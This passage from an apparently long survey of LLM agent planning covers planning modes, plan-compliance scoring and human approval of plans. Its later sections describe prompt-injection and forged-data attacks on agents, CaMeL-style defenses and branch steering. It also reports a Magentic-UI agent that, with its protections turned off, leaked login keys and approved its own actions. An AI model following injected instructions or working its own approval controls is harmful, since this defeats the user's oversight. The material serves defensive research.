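| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
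| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 29.6% |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5% | 45.2% | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 57.7% |

On SWE-bench, three ReAct runs did slightly better than search, so extra attempts can explain all of search's gain over a single run. On Mind2Web, the two methods scored within a point of each other. On ALFWorld and WebArena, search was still 13 to 39 points ahead.

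One likely reason is that search is prompted to produce plans that differ meaningfully, such as in where to look for an object, while three ReAct runs may all look in the same place. Search also had slightly more attempts, averaging 3.35 per task overall and 4.0 on WebArena with DeepSeek-V4.

The judge did not reliably pick a successful run. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 had at least one successful ReAct run in 59.4% of the tasks, but the runs the judge chose succeeded in only 45.2%, no better than a single run.

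Extra attempts could account for the apparent benefit of choosing a different mode for each task. With DeepSeek-V4, search alone solved 58.0% of the WebArena tasks, while at least one of the four modes solved 73.6%. But running all four modes gives the agent more attempts, and when Oota and colleagues ran search three times instead, at least one run solved 74.4% of the tasks.

They made the same comparison for ten combinations of model and test, using the best mode for each. Three runs of the best mode and one run of each of the four modes solved nearly the same share of tasks, differing by at most 2.7 points. Most of the apparent benefit of choosing a mode for each task therefore seems to come from having more attempts.

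All these figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so they show what an agent would score with a perfect judge. A deployed agent would do worse. In the table of ReAct runs, scores were 7 to 16 points lower with the real judge than with a perfect one.

The attempts weren't equal in every case, either. Where search was the best mode, three runs of it meant about ten complete attempts at the task, while running each of the four modes once meant about six. A comparison on ALFWorld avoids this by leaving search out and giving each side three attempts:

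| Model | Predefined, sequential and hierarchical, once each | Hierarchical, three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 89.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | 84.3% | 89.6% |
| Gemma-4 | 78.1% | 81.3% |

Repeating the strongest of the three modes worked better with every model. This comparison also assumes a perfect judge, but for both sides.

Like the tree search on websites, repeated attempts need an environment that the developer can reset. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* found that spreading extra computation evenly over a web agent's steps was inefficient, and recommends using it only at steps where the model's proposed actions differ.

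### How often ReAct kept to its plan

ReAct may have gained little from a plan because it often didn't follow the plan. Oota and colleagues wrote a program that searches a trajectory for actions that match each step of the declared plan. A trajectory passes if every step that the program can check has a match and the matches come in the planned order, even if there are extra actions in between.

The share of trajectories that passed ranged from 12% for Gemma-4 on SWE-bench to 68% for DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena. The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the three tests other than WebArena, but the detailed results for those tests go down to 12%. Longer plans usually passed less often, as the results for DeepSeek-V4 show:

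| Steps in the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 36.7% | 39.2% | 25.6% | 68.7% |
| 6–7 | 21.4% | 31.2% | 15.5% | 64.1% |
| 8–10 | 0% | 10.0% | 21.2% | 45.0% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 5.9% | 0% | 24.7% |

The zeros are based on only a few plans. Much of the decline may also occur because longer plans have more steps to miss, without the agent becoming much less likely to follow each one. If an agent follows each step with a probability of 81%, independently of the others, it follows all of a four- or five-step plan about 39% of the time and all of a nine-step plan about 15% of the time. The Mind2Web figures are close to this, at 39.2% for four or five steps and 10.0% for eight to ten.

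Length may also explain why hierarchical plans did badly. On ALFWorld, ReAct followed 1–11% of them, compared with 31–49% of sequential plans, but the hierarchical plans had about twice as many steps.

The exact percentages are uncertain because it's often unclear whether a trajectory follows a plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld trajectories, and Oota and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 between the program and one person, 0.34 between the program and the other, and 0.35 between the two people.

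Departing from a plan can also be right, as in case A of the trip, where the planned hotel is full and the agent books another.

Oota and colleagues say that the four modes, unlike ReAct, preserve the plan's structure by design, but they didn't run the same check on the modes. Their evidence is that the program handed out the subtasks in the planned order, and a worker that treats its subtask as a suggestion may still do something else.

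The SWE-bench results also cast doubt on whether the modes succeed by carrying out their plans. Hierarchical was the best mode there, but with DeepSeek-V4 it completed only 16% of its planned steps and finished the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks. Splitting up the task, or just calling the model more often, may have helped more than following the plan.

How good a plan looks before it runs is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. Another language model rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing their outcomes. With DeepSeek-V4, the plans given to ReAct had an average rating of 2.84, and ReAct succeeded in 48% of the tasks. Search's plans averaged 2.53, but search succeeded in 91% of the tasks covered by the ratings. Within each method, the correlation between a plan's rating and success was never above 0.18.

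### Letting the model choose a mode

Oota and colleagues also had each model choose one of the four modes for every task. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, this did worse than using the best single mode for all tasks. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 72.1% of the tasks when it chose the mode and 91.8% when it always used search. The exception was Gemma-4 on WebArena, which scored 43.2% with its own choices and 37.8% with the best single mode.

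A model could do badly here because it uses one mode too often overall, or because it matches modes to tasks poorly. To separate these explanations, the researchers shuffled each model's choices among the tasks. A model that had chosen search for 30% of the tasks still used it for 30%, but for different ones. If the model had matched modes to tasks well, shuffling should have lowered its success rate.

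Shuffling the models' choices made almost no difference. In the ten combinations tested, the original choices scored between 2.5 points lower and 0.9 points higher than the shuffled ones, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The choices therefore seem to reflect the models' general preferences more than the needs of each task.

Extra reasoning before choosing a mode didn't reliably help. With DeepSeek-V4 it lowered the success rate on all four tests, including from 72.1% to 65.6% on ALFWorld. Showing the models example tasks, each paired with the mode that had worked best for it, helped more often. With reasoning turned on, the examples raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld from 65.6% to 81.2%. But Oota and colleagues note that the examples rarely made the models better at telling tasks apart, so the examples may mainly have led the models to choose the stronger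 modes more often. For now, a developer is probably better off trying the modes on a sample of real tasks and using the best one for every task.

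## Checking whether an agent follows its plan

An agent can fix a bug without running the tests in its plan, or carry out every step of a bad plan and fail. Its success rate therefore doesn't show whether it follows its plans. To check that, a reviewer has to compare the plan with the trajectory and decide which differences matter.

### Why a plan in the prompt is only advice

Many coding agents receive their plan as instructions at the start of the prompt. The model reads the plan $P$ along with the history and then chooses one action:

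$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid P, h_t).$$

This formula does not restrict $a_t$ to the actions in $P$. The history also grows while the plan stays the same length. If the plan takes up 200 tokens and each step adds 500, the plan makes up 7% of the combined text after five steps and less than 1% after 50. A short instruction can still have a strong effect, but a growing amount of file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning also influences the next action. This may be one reason ReAct so often strayed from its plans in the tests by Oota and colleagues.

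As a conversation gets longer, an agent can stop obeying prohibitions while still following positive instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes a debugging session in which Mistral Large 3 had to include an incident number and avoid bullet points. At turn 13, it included the number in every response but used bullet points in 63% of them. Three of the four models showed this pattern. An agent may therefore book the hotel as instructed but break the rule against paying before asking the user.

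### Scoring a trajectory against a plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, developed a compliance score for SWE-agent, a program that lets a model fix bugs in software projects. Its standard plan has four phases:

1. Navigation: find the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validation: test the fix.

A program assigns each action to a phase. For example, a newly written test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Running the project's existing tests counts as outside the plan. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program (a kappa of 0.99). Agreement was much lower when Oota and colleagues checked individual plan steps, probably because broad phases are easier to recognize.

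Write $\Phi$ for the set of planned phases, $m$ for their number, and $S$ for the set of phases in the trajectory. The score combines three measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{m}, \qquad \text{order} = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{m}{|\Phi \cup S|}.$$

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once. Fidelity falls when the agent does things that belong to no planned phase. To find $L$, list the step at which each planned phase first occurs, in the order of the plan. $L$ is the length of the longest increasing sequence that remains after crossing out any numbers that spoil the order. Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

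$$\text{compliance} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}.$$

In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts writing tests at step 1 and doesn't look through the code until step 5. It first edits the code at step 8 and validates the edit at step 10. The first occurrences, in the order of the plan, are 5, 1, 8 and 10. Crossing out the 5 leaves 1, 8, 10, so $L = 3$ and the order score is 3/4. The table compares this run with two others, assuming that only the last one includes an action outside the plan.

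| What the agent does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug before navigating | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigates, patches and stops | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Follows the plan and also runs existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

Skipping a phase lowers both coverage and order, so the penalty is larger than for a phase in the wrong place. There is no penalty for repetition, because the order score uses only first occurrences and fidelity counts the kinds of extra action, not how often each one happens.

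The score also doesn't reflect the details of each call. In case B of the trip, an agent that moves everything to Wednesday still checks rooms, books a train, books a hotel and sends an email, so it scores a perfect 1 even if the user wanted to travel on Tuesday. A reviewer has to check dates, amounts and recipients separately.

### What happens when the plan changes

Liu and colleagues applied the score to 21,120 SWE-agent trajectories from four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) on two sets of real bugs, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. They tested eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase missing, two with added phases, one with the phases reordered, and one with regular reminders.

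On SWE-bench Verified, removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which went through most of the standard phases anyway. Without the plan, the two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from navigation to a patch. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, even though it had followed the plan least closely, so a plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't follow it well.

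Models generally did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the plan left out only reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug less often than with no plan, and they fixed fewer bugs. The models may have treated the omitted phase as unnecessary. Leaving out validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly but made little difference to DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway. DeepSeek-R1's results are a poor guide here because it wrote malformed tool calls in 349 of the 497 tasks when the plan left out reproduction.

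Adding sensible phases didn't help either. In one plan, the agent had to run the project's existing tests at the start and end. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran these tests, and their results barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, perhaps because the long test output distracted it from finding the fault. Asking for a final summary of the changes had little effect on these three models.

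Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. Compliance clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders may also have helped in ways the compliance score doesn't measure, such as keeping agents from exploring irrelevant folders. Reminders take little extra compute, since ten copies of a 200-token plan add 2,000 tokens to a 50-step history, and adding each copy at the end leaves the cached text before it usable.

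A harness can also send reminders only when the agent seems to need them. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has eight triggers for reminders, including five file reads in a row, an attempt to finish with tasks still open, and an approved plan that the agent isn't carrying out. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) also favors selective reminders, based on tests of a separate memory agent that decides when to step in.

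On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models in particular often went back and forth between navigation and patching without reaching validation. This may be because the bugs are harder, or because the models are less likely to have seen them in training. The 13% is a rough estimate, since it comes from only 31 tasks, chosen because at least one model could solve them with the standard plan.

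### When departing from the plan makes sense

GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy tasks, where the bug report tended to contain enough information to find the fault. It followed the plan more closely on harder tasks, so its failed runs scored slightly higher for compliance than its successful ones, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Rewarding this model for compliance could make it do unnecessary work on easy bugs.

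For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs had significantly higher plan compliance than failed runs. But this doesn't prove that compliance caused the success, because a run that breaks down early has less chance to complete every phase.

Following the plan sometimes caused the failure. Each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan, and 4 to 16 of these per model remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for random variation. In these cases, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and it then kept changing its patch without success. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They warn that the model may have remembered the fix from training.

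Following a plan is therefore only as useful as the plan is good. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the plan itself, using 4,209 cases. It records whether each plan is correct, grades how serious its faults are, and sorts them into six types, such as broken constraints and invented facts. A plan that differs from the reference solution still counts as correct if it would work and meets the constraints.

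They also tested whether better plans lead to better results. On 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, writing a plan first changed three models' scores by −1.6 to +2.9 points. When Gemini 3 Pro criticized each plan and the model revised it before acting, scores rose by a further 3.4 to 5.5 points. Some of this gain may come from a stronger model's help.

### Reading a log

A reviewer can sort departures by what caused them and what they put at risk. These examples come from the trip:

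| Departure | Example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | The agent checks the room price twice | It changes neither the outcome nor anything the user cares about |
| Useful | The agent books the Park Hotel because the Station Hotel is full | A result gives a reason for it, and the new action meets every requirement |
| Worrying | The agent emails the itinerary before the hotel confirms | It skips a check, breaks a requirement or has no reason in the log |

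Some departures are both useful and worrying, such as moving the trip to Wednesday in case B without asking the user.

The reviewer should check each action against the plan in force at the time, so actions taken after a revision should match the revised plan. The goal-plan-action framework in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the quality of the plan separately from whether the actions follow it. The plan-quality score includes whether a revision deals with the problem that triggered it.

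Next, the reviewer should find the first departure from the plan and read the observation just before it. If a tool failed, switching to another may be the right response. Sun and colleagues tested whether models switch by making a tool return an error while a suitable substitute was available. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78% of cases and GPT-4o in 42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried the broken tool again in 24% of cases. A departure that doesn't follow a failure like this needs closer attention.

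The steps before payments, deletions and messages deserve the most care. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) warns that during long tasks, earlier safeguards can drop out of an agent's active context, which can lead to irreversible actions. Agents may also act without first checking the state of their environment. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) checked every action against a hidden set of rules. Agents that worked through tools changed the environment far more often than they inspected it, and most of their failed runs ended with an action that the current state didn't allow.

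Finally, the reviewer should compare the whole run with the original request. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent can drift from its goal through a series of actions that each look plausible. Checking each action only against the one before it would miss this drift.

A language model can do some of this reading. Human reviewers found 281 errors in 59 logs from a research agent. Of these, 65 involved a failure to follow the plan, and only 14 involved the quality of the plan. Jia and colleagues built a judge for plan-following that caught 89% of the 65 errors, but only about half of the errors it flagged were of this type. They believe its real precision is higher, because the human reviewers had missed some errors. Such a judge is better suited to choosing which parts of a log a person should read than to making the final decision. It also needs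 the log to show the agent's plan, so Jia and colleagues couldn't use it on two of their three sets of logs.

### Putting the plan in the program

A developer can have the program enforce a plan instead of asking the model to follow it. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarize eight web pages. If the model chooses each step, it may fetch the first page twice and skip the fifth. The program can prevent this by looping over the eight addresses, visiting each once, and calling the model only to write each summary.

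On OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, their agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of tasks in at most 15 steps. The public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps. The comparison is weak evidence for program control, because the two agents may differ in other ways.

*From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the model and the rules the same. Some forbidden content still reached readers when the rules were only in the prompt, but code that checked the output blocked every violation.

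A program can also leave the choice of actions to the model and check each call before it runs. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write rules such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation" in a formal language. A program uses the same rules to block calls and to score finished logs. They tested seven models on artificial arithmetic tasks in which following a given procedure was part of the assignment. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls, so testing only its final answers would have missed the ordering failures.

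The results depended on how the program responded to a violation. In one setting, it blocked the call and issued a warning, but let the model go ahead if it repeated the same call. This improved compliance for five of the seven models and raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.60 to 0.87. In another setting, the program ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, and three models scored lower than they had without enforcement. Outside a test, ending a run can also do harm if the agent has already paid for something.

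A program can't enforce some rules by checking one call at a time. It can block an email that comes too early, but it has to wait until the run ends to check whether the agent sent one at all.

Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended research may work better when the model, rather than a fixed program, decides what to do next. For the trip, a developer could write only two rules into the program: the model can't pay before checking the price, and it can't send an email before it has both confirmations. The model could still choose another hotel or propose another day.

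## Using plans for human approval and protection against attack

A developer can write a rule that stops an agent from paying before it has checked the price, but can't write rules for everything a user cares about. In case B of the trip, moving to Wednesday fits the budget but may be wrong because the meeting is on Tuesday. The agent can learn this by showing the user its plan. If the model writes the plan before it reads any outside content, the plan can also limit what an attacker can make the agent do.

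### What the user can approve

The table compares the four capabilities from the user's side.

| Capability | What the user can know before the agent acts | When the user can step in | What the log should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop planning | Every call, but not the results | Before the first call, or later by stopping the run | The approved plan, the calls and the results |
| Step modification | The next action | Before any action | Each action and the observation before it |
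| Plan revision | The current plan, which may change | At the start and at each revision | Every version of the plan, and which ones the user approved |
| Trace-back | The current branch, which the agent may abandon | Before a new branch begins or the agent cancels anything | Abandoned branches, with their costs |

With a fixed plan, one approval covers the whole run. If the agent only modifies steps, the user can approve each action separately, but this makes a bad combination hard to spot. In case B, for example, a train at 120 looks fine by itself. The user can instead approve a range, such as any train and hotel on Tuesday for up to 300 in total, and have a program add up the payments. The agent could then switch to the hotel at 170 in case A without asking, but it would have to ask before moving the trip to Wednesday in case B.

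Revising a plan makes any earlier approval out of date. A developer can handle this by attaching each approval to one version of the plan and showing the user what changes in the next version.

After trace-back, a log of only the final branch can mislead a reviewer. In case C, the costs in that branch add up to 250, but the user has paid 280. The reviewer needs the abandoned branch to see that the other 30 was a cancellation fee and to judge whether the agent had a good reason to cancel.

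### Plausible plans with mistakes

Approval is useful only if people notice when a plan is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant built on GPT-3.5. Each person worked on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three had flaws.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

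| Task | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

User involvement made no significant difference on average, because it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Editing let a few people fix the currency plan, but some people damaged the alarm plan, which was already correct. On the trip task, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking each action helped, but most results were still wrong.

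People also trusted flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit the currency plan, 80–89% trusted it to produce a correct result, and it never did. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the software turned each step into only one action, so the assistant skipped a transaction. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would have looked sensible to anyone who forgot it, which makes the flaw harder to notice than, say, a wrong date. The participants also had none of their own money at risk, only a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result, and might have read more carefully if they had.

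Even among the 717 cases where the plan had the highest quality rating, about a third ended in a wrong result. Almost half of these failures came from wrong arguments in the tool calls. A user who approves a list of steps should therefore also see the amounts, dates and recipients before the agent acts on them.

People who edited plans reported more mental demand and frustration, and less confidence in the plan, than those who left planning to the assistant.

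### How often to ask

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that combines approval of plans with approval of actions. The agent shows the user a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. If the agent needs a new plan later, it asks for approval again.

For approval of single actions, the developer sorts action types into three classes. The agent always asks for approval before an irreversible action, such as uploading a file, and never asks before a harmless one, such as scrolling. A click could be irreversible or harmless, so a language model decides whether each one needs approval.

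To measure how much user input helps, the researchers had a second language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test that involves web browsing and files. The simulated user had a human-written plan for each question. The agent's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, and it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The result shows how much a well-informed user can help. It doesn't measure how well people review plans, because the simulated user never got tired and knew how to solve each task. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks.

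In a separate study, 12 people used the system for an hour. Many edited the plans to add their own preferences, and several wanted to be asked for approval before payments or emails. But six thought approving the addition of an item to a shopping cart was unnecessary, and three found it excessive to have to approve plan changes they had asked for. Four wanted to change a step that the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there, which is a form of trace-back.

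Too many requests can lead to approval fatigue, where people approve without reading. An hour is too short to measure this, but in a related case from the study, one participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust the result anyway. A developer can cut down on requests by treating a user's own edit as approval of that edit, and by reserving separate requests for actions that cost money or are hard to undo.

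Approval screens differ between products. According to Mozannar and colleagues, OpenAI's Deep Research asks the user clarifying questions before it starts, while GitHub's Copilot Workspace, a preview that ended in 2025, had a plan the user could edit. Claude Code's plan mode can base a plan on the project's files, which is an advantage over planning from the request alone. But an approved plan can still lead to incorrect edits, so the user still has to review the edits.

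### Instructions hidden in tool results

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a model will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invitation. The model receives the user's request and the tool's results as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions in the results as if the user had given them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hotel description containing an instruction for booking agents to reserve an expensive suite, even if the user wanted a simple room.

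Human approval can stop some of these attacks. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI in 24 scenarios with risky requests, fake pop-ups or prompt injections, and none succeeded under the default settings. In one scenario, the agent recognized a fake browser update, wrote a new plan and waited for approval. When the researchers turned the protections off, prompt injections made the agent leak private login keys and log in to its own interface to approve its actions. The agent therefore must not be able to operate the approval screen. These results don't show how much approval alone contributed, because the default settings also isolated the agent from the user's files and accounts.

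Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. Even an attentive user can misjudge an action if an attacker has already deceived the model that explains it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes three coding agents that asked for approval before they accepted a malicious change to a program. The reasoning they showed the user relied on a forged record of earlier checks, so the change looked safe. An approval screen should show the model's explanation alongside facts taken directly from the tools, such as the real author of the change.

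### What a fixed plan protects

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design called plan-then-execute, in which the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. Their example is a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to John Doe, with text to fill in later.

Suppose an attacker sends the user a calendar invitation with hidden instructions to forward private emails. The agent reads it in step 1, but can't add a call that forwards anything. The attacker also can't change the recipient in step 2, because the model wrote it before opening the calendar. However, the text of the email depends on the calendar, so the attacker could still insert a false appointment or a malicious link into the email.

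Security researchers say this protects the control flow (which calls run, in what order and under what conditions) but not the data flow (the values that pass from one call to another). In the trip's original plan, the day and the price of 140 come from the user's request, while the room comes from the hotel site. A dishonest hotel can influence which room the agent books, but it can't change the day or add a second payment.

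The protection is weaker when the tools are broad. An agent that has committed only to searching for files and moving them could still move private files to a public folder if an injection controls which files and which folder. The design also doesn't help if the user pastes malicious text into the request, and it requires the model to write the plan before it reads untrusted content. A coding agent in plan mode reads the project before it plans, so an instruction hidden in one of those files could influence the plan that the user approves.

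### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds protection for the data. It uses two language models and an interpreter, the program that runs the plan:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a program. It never reads the tools' results.
2. The interpreter runs the program and stores each result in a variable.
3. When the program needs a detail from untrusted text, such as a price on a web page, it calls a quarantined model. This model can read the text but can't use any tools.
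4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of policies.

In the trip example, a policy could require that the recipient of an email come from the user's request. If the quarantined model took an address from the hotel's web page, the label would show this, and the interpreter would block the email.

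In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a test with simulated email, chat, banking and travel tools. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They suggest checking read-only calls lightly and saving the strictest checks for payments and other actions that the agent can't reverse.

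Choi and colleagues ran a newer comparison on 96 AgentDojo tasks, all with GPT-5.2. They tried 935 existing injections of instructions and 108 attacks with forged data, such as a message with a false sender. The injected instructions almost never worked, succeeding 0.2% of the time even against an ordinary ReAct agent. Newer models have had training to resist such instructions, though an attacker could write better ones. The forged data worked much more often:

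| Agent | Attacks with forged data that succeeded |
|---|---|
| ReAct with no added defense | 49.1% |
| Fixed plan (a system called IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| ReAct with rules on permitted calls (Progent) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

The fixed plan stopped only nine more of the 108 attacks than the ordinary agent did. That makes sense, because these attacks don't need new calls. The agent still does what the user asked, but with the wrong values. The result for CaMeL with normal policies is worse than its design would suggest, because a bug that Choi and colleagues found made some values lose their labels.

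Strict mode also tracks data that affects the program indirectly, for example by deciding which branch runs. It stopped every attack, but with no attack it completed only 35 of 96 tasks (36.5%), compared with 83 (86.5%) for the ordinary agent. Progent completed 81.4%, so a developer who can accept some successful attacks may prefer it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found the same trade-off in a rerun of CaMeL. The policies blocked every attack, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks. Without the policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models.

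### Plans with many branches

A fixed plan can still adapt to different results if the model writes branches for them, as in the script that chooses between Tuesday and Wednesday. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, used many more branches for agents that work by looking at a screen. Their privileged model never sees the screen, so its plan has to cover whatever might appear there, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

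With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this design kept up to 57% of an ordinary agent's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%.

When a plan has branches, an attacker who can't add an action can still trick the agent into taking a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, the plan included closing any cookie notice, and an advertisement that looked like one sent the agent to another website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model to check, didn't reliably stop such attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, but untrusted data can still determine which existing branch is taken, though it can't create new ones.

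*The LLMbda Calculus* describes an extreme case, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. CaMeL wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them. The plan was fixed, but it did not restrict the attacker in any useful way.

Foerster and colleagues point out that a user can inspect or approve a plan written in advance. This is realistic for a plan with four steps, but few users could review one with 213 lines and 40 branches, about half of which never run. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain-language steps for Magentic-UI for this reason, and accepted that its plans couldn't branch. The plan that an interpreter needs for security can therefore be very different from the one a person can approve. If a developer shows the user a summary, the program should check that it matches the code on important details such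 as payments and recipients.

### Attacks on the planner

Many agents separate the planner from the executor but still let untrusted data reach the planner. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system on tasks based on AgentDojo. The planner inspects the environment, gives instructions to the executor, reads the executor's report and can then revise the plan. *PEAR* inserted malicious instructions at three points and counted how often the system carried out a harmful action.

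| Where the attack entered | GPT-5 models | Gemini 2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's first input | 82% | 89% |
| The planner's message to the executor | 61% | 85% |
| The executor's report to the planner | 76% | 78% |

Attacks through the planner's first input worked best with both model families, probably because a false goal at that stage affects every later instruction. The gap was large for the GPT models and small for Gemini. When the attacker changed an agent's permanent instructions instead, attacks on the planner again worked better with GPT (84% versus 71%), but there was no difference with Gemini.

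These rates are much higher than the 0.2% that Choi and colleagues measured for injected instructions, partly because the attacker in PEAR can write directly into the messages between the agents or into their permanent instructions. The author of a web page normally can't do this, so the rates are a poor estimate of the risk from ordinary websites, but they do show why developers should protect the messages between planner and executor.

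Dong and colleagues also found that, within each model family, the pairs of models that completed more tasks were easier to attack. They suggest that models better at following instructions also follow malicious ones. The evidence is weak because they compared only three pairs per family and the differences were small.

### The conflict between repair and security

A closed-loop agent repairs its plan using the results it reads, and an attacker can write some of those results. In case B, the agent moves the trip to Wednesday because the hotel site lists rooms at 190. If the hotel raises its Tuesday price to push guests towards Wednesday, or if someone forges the price, the agent makes the same change. An open-loop agent ignores the forged price, but it also ignores the real one and books a trip that fails.

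In PEAR, Dong and colleagues compared planners that could see the earlier steps of a task with planners that couldn't. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as both planner and executor, seeing these steps raised the share of completed tasks from 28% to 62%. With GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5-mini as executor, the share rose from 70% to 87%. But what the planner reads includes the executor's reports, and attacks through those reports succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

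A planner can work in a closed loop without reading untrusted text. A system called Fides chooses one action at a time, like ReAct, but hides the content of tool results from the planner. When Foerster and colleagues adapted it to computer use, it solved 67% of 60 tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 65% for their version of CaMeL. Compared with an undefended agent, Fides used about 30 times as many tokens and CaMeL about twice as many.

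A system can also let the model read everything but track where each piece of data may go. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) does this with an ordinary ReAct loop. On AgentDojo, the system blocked every injection except one and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. In that one case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another, which the test counted as a successful attack. These results show that an agent can use step modification and still be well protected on this test, but the developer has to write policies that cover the harmful uses of each tool.

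A developer can also limit the form of the feedback. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the model reading untrusted text return only a restricted value, such as a number or a yes or no. For case B, the number 190 is enough for the planner to choose Wednesday. A false number could still change the day, but it couldn't carry an instruction to send an email. But the limit also excludes useful information, such as a hotel's offer to hold a room until someone phones.

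## Combining the four capabilities in one agent

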